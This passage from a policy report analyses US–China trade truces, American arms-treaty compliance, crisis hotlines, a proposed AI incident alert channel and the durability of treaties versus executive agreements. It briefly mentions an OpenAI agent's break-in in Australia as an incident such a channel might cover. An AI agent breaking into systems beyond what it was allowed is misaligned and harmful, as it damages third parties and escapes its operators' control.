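|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | 90 days | Rare-earth licenses, chip warning, design software, visas | Repaired in London, renewed in August |
| Stockholm, August 2025 | 90 days | Ownership rule, wider rare-earth controls, threat of a 100% tariff | Replaced at Busan 11 days before it expired |
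| Busan, October 2025 | One year | Farm purchases and rare-earth shipments below American expectations | Extended almost seven weeks early |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two months | Rule on remote access to chips | Leaders reportedly agreed in November to maintain it |

Short deals work like Schelling's small payments, because neither side risks much by trusting the other for 90 days. Most of the steps were also easy to reverse, so a side that felt cheated could restore a tariff or withhold export licenses until the other side gave way.

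These deals are weak because each deadline or summit is another chance to apply pressure. The ownership rule came a month before the Busan meeting, the Phase One investigation six days before it, and the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The timing may not always have been deliberate, since the two governments now meet so often that almost any date falls near a meeting. Either way, businesses have trouble planning around these deals. For example, a Chinese laboratory choosing chips for the next three years can't rely on a two-month truce.

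The record also covers only about eighteen months under the same two presidents, both of whom wanted the truce to continue. Phase One, which was binding and had no end date, did not collapse either, but China fell far short of its targets and the United States took years to object.

An AI deal could copy the short terms, with incident reporting renewed every few months. Short terms would work less well for a limit on training frontier models, because a government can restore a suspended tariff in a day but cannot undo what its rival learned from a secret training run.

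## How well has the United States kept its arms agreements?

Since the 1960s, the United States has mostly obeyed its arms treaties with rivals while it stayed in them, but it has left several agreements early and failed to ratify others. The American promise that Chinese officials cite most often dates from 1982, when the United States told China it would limit arms sales to Taiwan but privately attached conditions that Beijing never accepted.

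### The 1982 communiqué on Taiwan

The United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979 without settling whether the United States could keep arming Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. That year Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself. China objected, and on 17 August 1982 the two governments made a political commitment in a joint communiqué.

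In the sixth paragraph of the text, published by the Reagan Library (1982), the United States said that it did not seek "a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan". It promised that its sales would not exceed the level of the years since 1979 in quality or quantity, and said it intended to reduce them gradually, leading "over a period of time to a final resolution". Only the limit on sales was specific enough to check, though it included no figure.

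China had demanded an end to all US arms sales to Taiwan within a certain period, but Washington refused, according to cables published by the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy in Taipei. In July 1982 the State Department told its representative in Taipei to assure Taiwan's president that the proposed ceiling would allow higher sales than in the previous 18 months. In *Taiwan Arms Issue*, Secretary of State George Shultz (1982) told President Ronald Reagan two days before the announcement that the final changes China had accepted were "favorable to us".

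On the day of the communiqué, Reagan sent Shultz and the defense secretary a secret memo, *Arms Sales to Taiwan* (Reagan 1982), which made any reduction in arms sales "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. Reagan added that the United States would maintain Taiwan's defense capability relative to China's. This second instruction is harder to reconcile with the communiqué. If China bought better aircraft without threatening anyone, Taiwan would need better aircraft too, and supplying them would exceed the communiqué's limit on quality.

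The first condition was partly public. In a statement that day, also published by the Reagan Library, Reagan said sales would continue "with the full expectation" that China's approach would remain peaceful. The communiqué also mentions China's "fundamental policy" of seeking peaceful reunification just before the American promise. But China described this as its own policy on an internal affair and did not agree that the promise would lapse if the policy changed.

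Washington also gave Taiwan what were later called the Six Assurances, including that it had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales or to consult Beijing about them. In his cable, Shultz asked Taiwan to publish the assurances without linking them to Reagan. The US government was therefore telling Beijing that sales would fall and Taipei that they would continue, which could both be true for a while but probably not forever.

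### From the F-16s to the package on hold

American arms sales to Taiwan declined during the 1980s, although American companies helped Taiwan design its own fighter. On 2 September 1992, two months before an election, President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, worth about $6 billion, at the Texas factory that built them. The F-16 was far better than the F-5E fighters the United States had supplied before, and the deal was worth several times a normal year's sales.

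The Bush administration argued that Taiwan's aircraft were wearing out and that China had just bought advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia. China called the sale a violation and withdrew from talks with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council on limiting arms sales to the Middle East.

On any ordinary reading, the F-16 sale broke the ceiling. The American defense is that the ceiling depended on China remaining peaceful, but this defense is weak for 1992. China was modernizing its air force, but representatives of the two sides of the strait held talks in Hong Kong that autumn. The defense is stronger for later sales, since China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 and now sends aircraft and ships toward the island almost daily. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the American position is that such intimidation has called China's peaceful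 intentions into question.

The Trump administration released Reagan's memo in full in September 2019, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. A spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office called it "totally wrong and invalid", China Daily reported. China has a reasonable objection, since a government can't normally rely on a condition it kept secret. But Beijing had fair warning from Washington's public statements that force against Taiwan would end American restraint.

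In January 2026, Congress informally cleared a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, but by November President Trump had not formally notified Congress of it. The sale can't advance until he does, according to PBS News' *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying U.S.-China ties*. After meeting Xi in May, Trump said he was holding the package "in abeyance", that it "depends on China", and that it was "a very good negotiating chip" (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

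Trump also said that he had discussed the sales with Xi, and asked whether he was supposed to refuse to do so because of an agreement from 1982. Read literally, Reagan's assurance that the United States "has not agreed" to consult Beijing only describes the 1982 negotiations. Trump's conversation went against the spirit of the assurance more clearly than its wording, and the assurances aren't legally binding.

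The administration gives a different reason for the delay, its own need for munitions in the Iran war, according to Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026). A Taiwanese defense expert quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), an Associated Press story, also blames limited production. Other sales are continuing, including an $11 billion package from late 2025, and Taiwan received its first five new F-16Vs in October and November. In September Taiwan's defense minister said American officials had assured him their policy was unchanged, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

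Supply problems are real, but they don't explain why Trump said the sale depended on China. Glaser and Munk count three earlier disruptions since 2005, often because Washington feared losing Chinese cooperation. They think Beijing takes the current hold as proof that it has a say in the timing, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when Trump lifts it. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) argues that arms sales should depend on Taiwan's needs and American law, and that Trump should not use the sales as leverage.

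The hold brings American conduct closer to the 1982 promise to China but hardly makes that promise more credible. Trump has said that the package is available for bargaining, not that the communiqué obliges him to sell less, so Beijing has reason to expect the sale to go ahead once he wants something else.

### Agreements the United States left or never ratified

The Taiwan case is a dispute over what a promise meant. In most of the other cases that count against the United States, its government openly left an agreement or could not get one through the Senate.

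| Agreement | What the United States did | Reason it gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Signed it, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 | Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests or that old weapons would stay reliable without testing | The treaty never took effect, but the United States continued its own pause in testing |
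| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Stopped fuel deliveries in late 2002 | North Korea had a secret uranium program | North Korea expelled inspectors and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Left in June 2002 after six months' notice | It needed defenses against terrorists and hostile smaller states | Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Left in May 2018 and restored sanctions | The limits expired too soon and did not cover missiles | Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
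| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Left in August 2019 after six months' notice | Russia had deployed a banned missile, and China was not bound | Both countries were free to deploy such missiles |

The test-ban treaty won 48 votes in the Senate, 19 short of the number it needed. The United States therefore did not fully commit to the treaty, but it still did most of what the treaty required. It had stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and continued that pause for more than 25 years after the vote. China signed the treaty on the same day as the United States and has not ratified it either, so this case offers little evidence about which country is more reliable.

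The ABM Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles so that Washington and Moscow would not have to keep building more missiles to overcome them. When President George W. Bush withdrew, he argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and did not accuse Russia of cheating. Russia's first reaction was mild, and the two countries signed a new treaty on warheads in May 2002. But Russia later developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other unusual weapons. President Vladimir Putin has said they are meant to counter American missile defenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). China was not a party to the treaty, but it also had reason to object to the withdrawal, because defenses that could not stop Russia's large arsenal might still stop China's much smaller one.

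Both sides failed to keep the Agreed Framework, a political commitment. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. The oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, although the target for completing the first one was 2003. Meanwhile, North Korea was seeking another route to a bomb by enriching uranium. Its cheating was the more serious failure, but the plutonium freeze held for eight years and ended after Washington cut off the oil.

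The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty is the easiest to defend. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it spent more than four years trying to resolve the problem before giving notice of withdrawal. Its NATO allies supported its finding that Russia had violated the treaty.

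Russia had complaints of its own, including that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The Pentagon denied this. But 16 days after leaving the treaty, the United States tested a cruise missile from a related launcher, which gave Russia's complaint somewhat more weight. In 2024, the United States sent a launcher to the Philippines that could hit China with missiles the treaty had banned.

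The Iran deal is the worst case for the United States. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits when Trump withdrew from the deal. The deal was a political commitment, so Washington could argue that withdrawing broke no law, although critics said it defied a UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal. China, which was also a party, saw a new American president abandon his predecessor's promise to a partner that was still complying.

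### What the United States carried out

Despite these exits, the United States routinely complied with arms agreements for years. The INF Treaty operated for 31 years. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Defense Department has called the arms reductions under START I, signed in 1991, the largest in history. The United States also observed the limits of SALT II for several years although the Senate never approved the treaty, then exceeded them in 1986 after accusing the Soviet Union of violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has also joined, the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, eleven years after the deadline. The public record of these treaties shows no US violation comparable to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.

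New START, which President Obama signed with Russia in 2010, is the best recent test. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 800 launchers in total. The two countries exchanged data every six months, and each could carry out 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A 2012 State Department presentation shows that both used all 18 in the first year and exchanged more than 2,200 notifications. At that point the United States still had 1,737 deployed warheads and 1,040 launchers. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

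Russia had one long-running complaint about American compliance. The United States had met part of its target by disabling four launch tubes on each ballistic missile submarine, and Russia said it could not confirm that the change was permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the tubes, but only from March 2026. The date suggests that Congress meant to respect the treaty until it ended, though the decision to fund the work also suggests that Russia was right to doubt that the change was permanent.

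New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, partly because of American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then did the same. American reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although the 2024 report said Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit slightly for part of the year.

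### After New START expired

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea. But the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump wrote that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

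Since then, the two countries' long-range nuclear forces have been without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Russia's foreign minister told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. When asked, the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do this, according to *State Department Official*, a story on the news site Antiwar.com. On 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting formal nuclear talks, either with Washington alone or with China included, RIA Novosti reported.

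The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and that the deployed US and Russian arsenals could nearly double if both countries used all their spare capacity. It considers this highly unlikely.

The American defense is that Washington broke no promise and had little left to preserve. New START allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) supports letting the treaty lapse and includes the argument that a treaty "requires at least two parties", and Russia had stopped implementing this one in 2023. In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2025) counts at least nine arms agreements that Russia has violated under Putin. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official,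 objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and placed no limits on China.

China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, replied to DiNanno by calling the United States the "culprit" for a worsening arms race and urging it to respond positively to Putin's offer, according to Liang. Shen also said China would not join disarmament talks at this stage, because the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

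Shen has a point about the offer, since an informal freeze would have required little of Washington, which could have ended it at any time. But the freeze would have been hard to verify without inspections, and a country that accepts no limits itself can more easily make this criticism. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China might have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

The dispute over Taiwan has also disrupted nuclear talks. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear risks in November 2023, but China broke off the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to the island. The argument over the 1982 communiqué has therefore made it harder for the two countries to negotiate on other military matters.

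### Is a lawful exit better than a broken promise?

Leaving a treaty under its own terms isn't a violation. New START allowed either party to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests", and each government was the judge of its own interests. Without such clauses, governments might refuse to sign arms treaties. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties openly, which gave Russia warning, so its exits did less damage than Russia's secret breach of the INF Treaty.

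The distinction matters much less to a partner that has already made its concessions. Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. When the United States restored sanctions, Iran lost most of what it had received in return, and the argument that a political commitment isn't legally binding did not make up for that loss. Russia lost far less when the United States left the ABM Treaty, because it still had enough missiles to overwhelm any American defense.

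A partner needs enough notice to undo its own concessions. After it began exceeding the nuclear deal's limits, Iran took about two years to enrich uranium to 60%, well above its level before the deal. Three months' notice would have helped it little. The United States could put weapons back on its bombers within three months, but adding warheads across its submarine force would take many months.

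China gave up relatively little for the 1982 promise, mainly its threat to downgrade relations, and it could have revived that threat after the F-16 sale. An AI agreement could require concessions that are harder to take back. If China paused training a frontier model for a year and the United States then lawfully withdrew, China could not recover the lost year, however much notice it received. The same would be true for the United States if China withdrew.

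## Do US–China hotlines work in a crisis?

Answering a phone is far easier for a government than pausing AI training for a year, yet Beijing has left American calls unanswered in several crises. Since 1998 the two countries have set up two hotlines and a series of agreements on military safety. These arrangements work fairly well in calm periods but have often failed in the first days of a crisis, though China has always returned to the talks eventually. The new AI incident channel could also fail early in a crisis.

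### What the channels require

| Channel | What the two sides agreed to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline, 1998 | A secure line between the two presidents | Whether anyone picks up |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Annual meetings on safety at sea and in the air | How ships and aircraft should behave |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | A line between the Pentagon and China's defense ministry | Whether either side must take a call |
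| Memorandum on notification, 2014 | Voluntary notice of major military activities | Which activities to report |
| Memorandum on encounters, 2014, extended in 2015 | Safe distances, radio contact and no mock attacks | What happens after a breach, since the rules are not legally binding |

Neither hotline agreement obliges a government to answer, so China did not break a promise by failing to answer. It came closer to breaking one when it canceled meetings that the two countries are supposed to hold every year under the maritime agreement.

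The defense link is also slow. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice.

### From Belgrade to the balloon

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said the bombing was a mistake. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang, but the two did not speak for a week.

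On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after both the bombing and the collision. Diplomats ended the 2001 dispute after 11 days with a letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorized landing. The maritime agreement became useful only later, when the two militaries discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam that September.

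In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by canceling calls between regional commanders, annual defense policy talks and the maritime meetings. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that China also suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement.

The following February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart over the defense link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defense ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Washington also withheld contact to show displeasure, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponing a trip to Beijing over the balloon. American sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became China's defense minister that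 March, gave Beijing a reason to refuse a meeting in June.

Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks in November 2023. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the previous two years, more than in the decade before, and it reported far fewer after the summit. These figures come only from the US side. The 2014 rules on encounters applied throughout, so the improvement probably came more from better relations than from the rules.

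When China suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan in July 2024, it left the military channels open. That September, it gave Washington advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. Beijing can therefore stop one set of talks in protest and still give some warnings.

The best-known success of a US–China hotline came in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the defense link to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). Ruhl adds that most crisis communications are classified. Unanswered calls are also more likely to become news than useful ones, so the public record may make hotlines look less effective than they are.

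### Safety equipment or a reward?

American officials treat hotlines as a safety measure that matters most when relations are worst. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 (2026) says that successive American administrations have consistently held this position and that China often cuts communication in protest.

Beijing has often treated military contact as a reward for good relations. Canceling talks is a convenient punishment because it harms China much less than a trade measure would, and the Americans plainly dislike it. Repeated requests from Washington to resume the talks make them more valuable as leverage.

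Chinese officials also worry that better safety rules would encourage American patrols near China. American officials have likened this objection to refusing to give speeding drivers seat belts. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu said the way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

Refusing to talk seems to have made US patrols more dangerous for both sides without stopping them. The United States resumed its surveillance flights about a month after the 2001 collision and continued them during the break in military talks in 2022 and 2023. The objection still has some logic, because a country might patrol less if every patrol risked a disaster.

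Chinese officials may sometimes fail to answer because they can't respond until their leaders have agreed on a position. This explanation fits 1999 and 2001 better than 2023, when the defense ministry gave a political reason for refusing the call. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* mentions critics' harsher view that Beijing has a long history of deception in military communication. In these crises, though, the main problem was that Beijing would not talk at all.

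### Why the Incidents at Sea agreement lasted

The American and Soviet navies did better. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the two governments signed in Moscow in May 1972, barred captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, shining searchlights at a ship's bridge or getting in the way of a formation they were following. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

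The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1985 a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, and the dispute that followed disrupted the annual meeting, but the navies later resumed talks.

The agreement lasted partly because its rules were concrete enough for an officer on deck to recognize a breach. Naval officers managed it with little publicity, so neither government had much to gain from withdrawing publicly. It also renewed automatically every three years unless one side ended it. Most importantly, both navies operated around the world and had ships to protect, and the agreement did not limit how many ships either could build.

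One of the worst failures of the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement came in February 1988, when Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through waters that Moscow claimed, to assert a right of passage that Moscow did not accept. Many encounters between American and Chinese forces resemble this case, because they take place near China and Beijing objects to the Americans being there at all. Still, Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has cited the agreement as a model for managing competition with the United States.

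An AI channel avoids the territorial problem, because China can report that a Chinese company's model has malfunctioned without conceding that American aircraft are allowed to fly near Hainan. China could still object that the channel makes it easier for American companies to release risky models, but Chinese companies might also cause an accident.

### What is known about the AI channel

According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), American negotiators proposed the alert system at talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the proposal. Leaving them out was sensible, because an emergency line is less reliable if either side can withhold it to win concessions on chips.

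The commitment that followed is a single sentence in each government's text. In November, Bessent said the channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). As reported, his description applies to either country's models wherever the victim is, so it could cover a case like the OpenAI agent's break-in in Australia. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the line was working.

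The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), but 愛傳媒 points out that the American list of outcomes does not mention it. Defense officials met in Washington on 2–3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

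In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the memorandum. If so, the United States is now causing the delay, after two decades of asking for better communication. Other military talks are continuing. Officers met in Shanghai later that month under the maritime agreement and reviewed how both sides had applied the 2014 rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

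### Who answers, and how fast?

Neither government has an obvious office to answer an AI alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides, in which the people who understand frontier models are not the ones with the power to make decisions. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has little experience with AI.

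Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with CAISI's help, and that China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Pairing diplomats with technical staff would fill the gap in expertise, but it would not help much if both had to wait for orders. The person on duty needs permission to confirm a few basic facts immediately, such as whether the model belongs to a company in that country and whether the government ordered the model's actions.

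The American official would need political protection too. After Milley's calls became public in 2021, Trump suggested they amounted to treason. A written mandate for the channel would make such an accusation harder to sustain.

A 48-hour wait would make the line almost useless in a crisis involving an AI system that can break into many networks in an afternoon. The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 is a better model because it carried written messages, which are easier to translate accurately than a tense conversation, and operators tested it every hour. Regular tests of an AI channel would quickly show whether one side had stopped answering.

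However fast a hotline is, a government can use it to share only what it knows. Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries still have poor systems for collecting incident reports at home, but they argue that building the channel can't wait. China has at least begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

### What should count as an incident?

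Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The high threshold would prevent frequent trivial alerts. But it would probably exclude the Australian break-in, and a line reserved for disasters might go unused for years. Karson and Koh therefore also want regular exchanges outside emergencies, so that the officials at each end know each other and the procedure.

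They would use other channels for attacks that one side attributes to the other government. This makes sense for a known attack, but in the first hours of an incident the victim may not know whether it was deliberate. A quick message that a system is out of control would be most useful then, so the rule should not stop either side from calling before it knows the cause.

Proposals also differ on whether reporting should be compulsory. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked a nuclear detonation, and to announce some missile launches in advance. Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI that could include notice of major training runs and new military systems. Karson and Koh prefer a voluntary channel, which would be easier to agree on. But as with the earlier hotlines, a government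 could ignore an alert without breaking its word. Requiring governments to acknowledge every alert within an hour would make silence a clear breach without revealing any secrets.

The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to go further and define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as too much to expect from the next phase of the dialogue.

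### Would the channel survive a Taiwan crisis?

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body, modeled partly on the maritime agreement, in which the two governments would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for alerts and review incidents. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The maritime agreement has lasted since 1998, but its meetings were among the first things China canceled after Pelosi's visit.

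Karson and Koh would put the channel in civilian hands because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political disputes. This may help a little, but the climate talks China suspended in 2022 were civilian too. A similar crisis could come soon if Trump releases the Taiwan arms package he has put on hold.

The alert line would be more likely to work in a crisis if it were separate from the AI dialogue, because Beijing could then cancel a meeting in protest and still answer an alert. Russia did something similar in 2023, when it suspended New START but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. China would be more likely to keep answering alerts if it thought the line protected its own cities and networks than if it saw the line mainly as something Washington wants.

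The channel could also lapse because of American politics. According to Asia Society, neither the AI talks that began in Geneva in 2024 nor the State Department post that helped run them lasted past the change of administration. Bessent's small Treasury staff may be just as temporary.

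## Can an American president bind the next one?

The AI talks that began in Geneva ended with the Biden administration, and nothing in American law obliged President Trump to continue them. The next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029, will likewise decide whether to keep Trump's own promises on AI. A president can make a promise harder to undo by involving the Senate or Congress as a whole, but can rarely make it impossible to undo. Trump has involved neither in the AI promises of 2026.

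### Who has to agree, and who can leave

The US Constitution mentions only treaties, but presidents make most binding agreements as executive agreements, which come in two kinds. A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in both houses of Congress, which usually approve such agreements in advance by passing a law that covers a class of them. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers, such as command of the armed forces.

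| Form | Who has to agree at the start | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | By giving the notice the treaty requires, in practice without asking the Senate |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority of both houses | Probably by giving notice, but any law that carries out the agreement stays until Congress repeals it |
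| Sole executive agreement | The president | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | The president, or an official acting for the president | By no longer doing what it calls for |

The Constitution contains no rule on who can end a treaty, and presidents have ended treaties on their own. In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would end its defense treaty with Taiwan, as Beijing had demanded. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case a year later without deciding whether Carter had needed the Senate's consent. China benefited from the same presidential power that now makes American promises to China less secure. Congress has tried to limit this power in one case, with a 2023 law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is uncertain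 whether the courts would enforce that law.

Congress can also override a treaty. In 1888 it barred Chinese laborers who had left the United States from coming back, although treaties with China protected their right to return. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next year because in American courts a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty. The United States was still bound by the treaties under international law, but the laborers could not enforce them.

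Political commitments are the easiest to abandon. They usually have no exit clause and so require no notice, and a president can end a dialogue by not scheduling the next meeting. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report important non-binding agreements to Congress, but Congress does not vote on them.

### How long American agreements last

The most detailed evidence on whether an agreement's form matters comes from the legal scholar Julian Nyarko's 2019 paper *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which compares the lifespans of 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko took the agreements from Treaties in Force, the State Department's official list, and used a companion guide to find the year each one dropped off. Only 5% of the agreements were treaties, and 20% of all the agreements ended during the period.

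Nyarko borrowed a method from medical research on how long patients survive. It can include agreements that were still in force when the data ended, although nobody yet knew their full lifespans. The main model is:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · e^(βx)

Here h is the risk that an agreement will end after lasting t years. The baseline risk, h₀, can rise or fall as agreements age. The variable x is a feature of the agreement, such as whether it is a treaty, and β measures how much that feature changes the risk. A negative β for treaties means they are less likely to end than executive agreements of the same age.

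Treaties might last longer for reasons unrelated to their form, so Nyarko controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject and the partner country. Some versions of the model also controlled for how many Senate seats the president's party held, or how hard it was for the president to pass legislation. Treaties lasted longer in every version. Nyarko could not distinguish sole executive agreements from those authorized by Congress, but treaties still lasted longer after he removed the shortest-lived 10% of agreements, assuming these were the sole executive agreements.

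By the model's estimate, a typical executive agreement from 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012, and a comparable treaty had a 15% chance. If the risk were constant, that would be about 2.3% a year for the executive agreement and 0.5% for the treaty, or roughly 9% and 2% over a four-year presidential term. In the repeated game described earlier, the high-stakes deal needed a detection chance of 0.67. This exit risk would raise that to about 0.82 for an executive agreement but only 0.70 for a treaty, even if China never left.

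The "typical" agreement in this estimate is a defense agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. Only 1% of the defense agreements in the data are treaties, so the comparison relies heavily on the model.

Nyarko's explanation builds on the political scientist Lisa Martin's idea that presidents show they are serious about a promise by choosing a treaty, which is harder to get approved than an executive agreement. A president who expects to abandon a promise has little reason to spend months collecting 67 Senate votes for it. If this is right, the difference in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be largest when the president has the least support in the Senate. A treaty's risk of ending was about 27% of an executive agreement's when Senate support was weak and about 31% when it was stronger. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Nyarko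 calls this evidence preliminary.

### Does lasting longer mean being more serious?

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Nyarko counts an agreement that expires on schedule as a failure, which Koremenos compares to calling a treatment a failure because the broken limb has healed. For example, the United States and Taiwan kept cooperating through four short food-aid agreements made between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and amounts each time.

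In Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, most had a planned end. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have one. Planned expiry could therefore explain much of the gap Nyarko found. Nyarko responds that governments may choose a short term because they doubt a promise will hold, but nobody has measured how often they do so for that reason.

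Long duration can also be a sign that an agreement demands little. Koremenos contrasts the UN convention against racial discrimination, which the United States joined permanently without changing much, with a series of temporary coffee agreements that required the United States to accept export quotas against its free-market principles. Downs and colleagues raised the same concern about easy promises.

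Edward Swaine adds in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that an agreement may leave the list because the other country withdrew or because the two sides replaced it with a better one. Other agreements stay on the list even though a party is violating them or everyone has forgotten them. Swaine also doubts that foreign governments pay much attention to the Senate. American senators, not the Soviet Union, insisted that SALT II be a treaty.

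Nyarko's percentages are therefore evidence of how long each kind of document stays in force, but a poor estimate of the chance that a president will break a promise. Still, the form of an agreement probably makes some difference. No president in the period could pass a treaty without votes from the other party, and a policy that both parties have voted for is less likely to end with the next election.

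The AI promises of 2026 would not appear in Nyarko's data, because Treaties in Force lists only binding agreements. By Koremenos's reasoning, a short, renewable agreement might suit AI better than a permanent treaty, since nobody knows what the technology will look like in five years. But the AI incident channel has no fixed term or renewal date. If the two governments put it in an agreement that renewed automatically, as the 1972 naval agreement did, the next president would at least have to decide to end it.

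### Reversals in American AI policy

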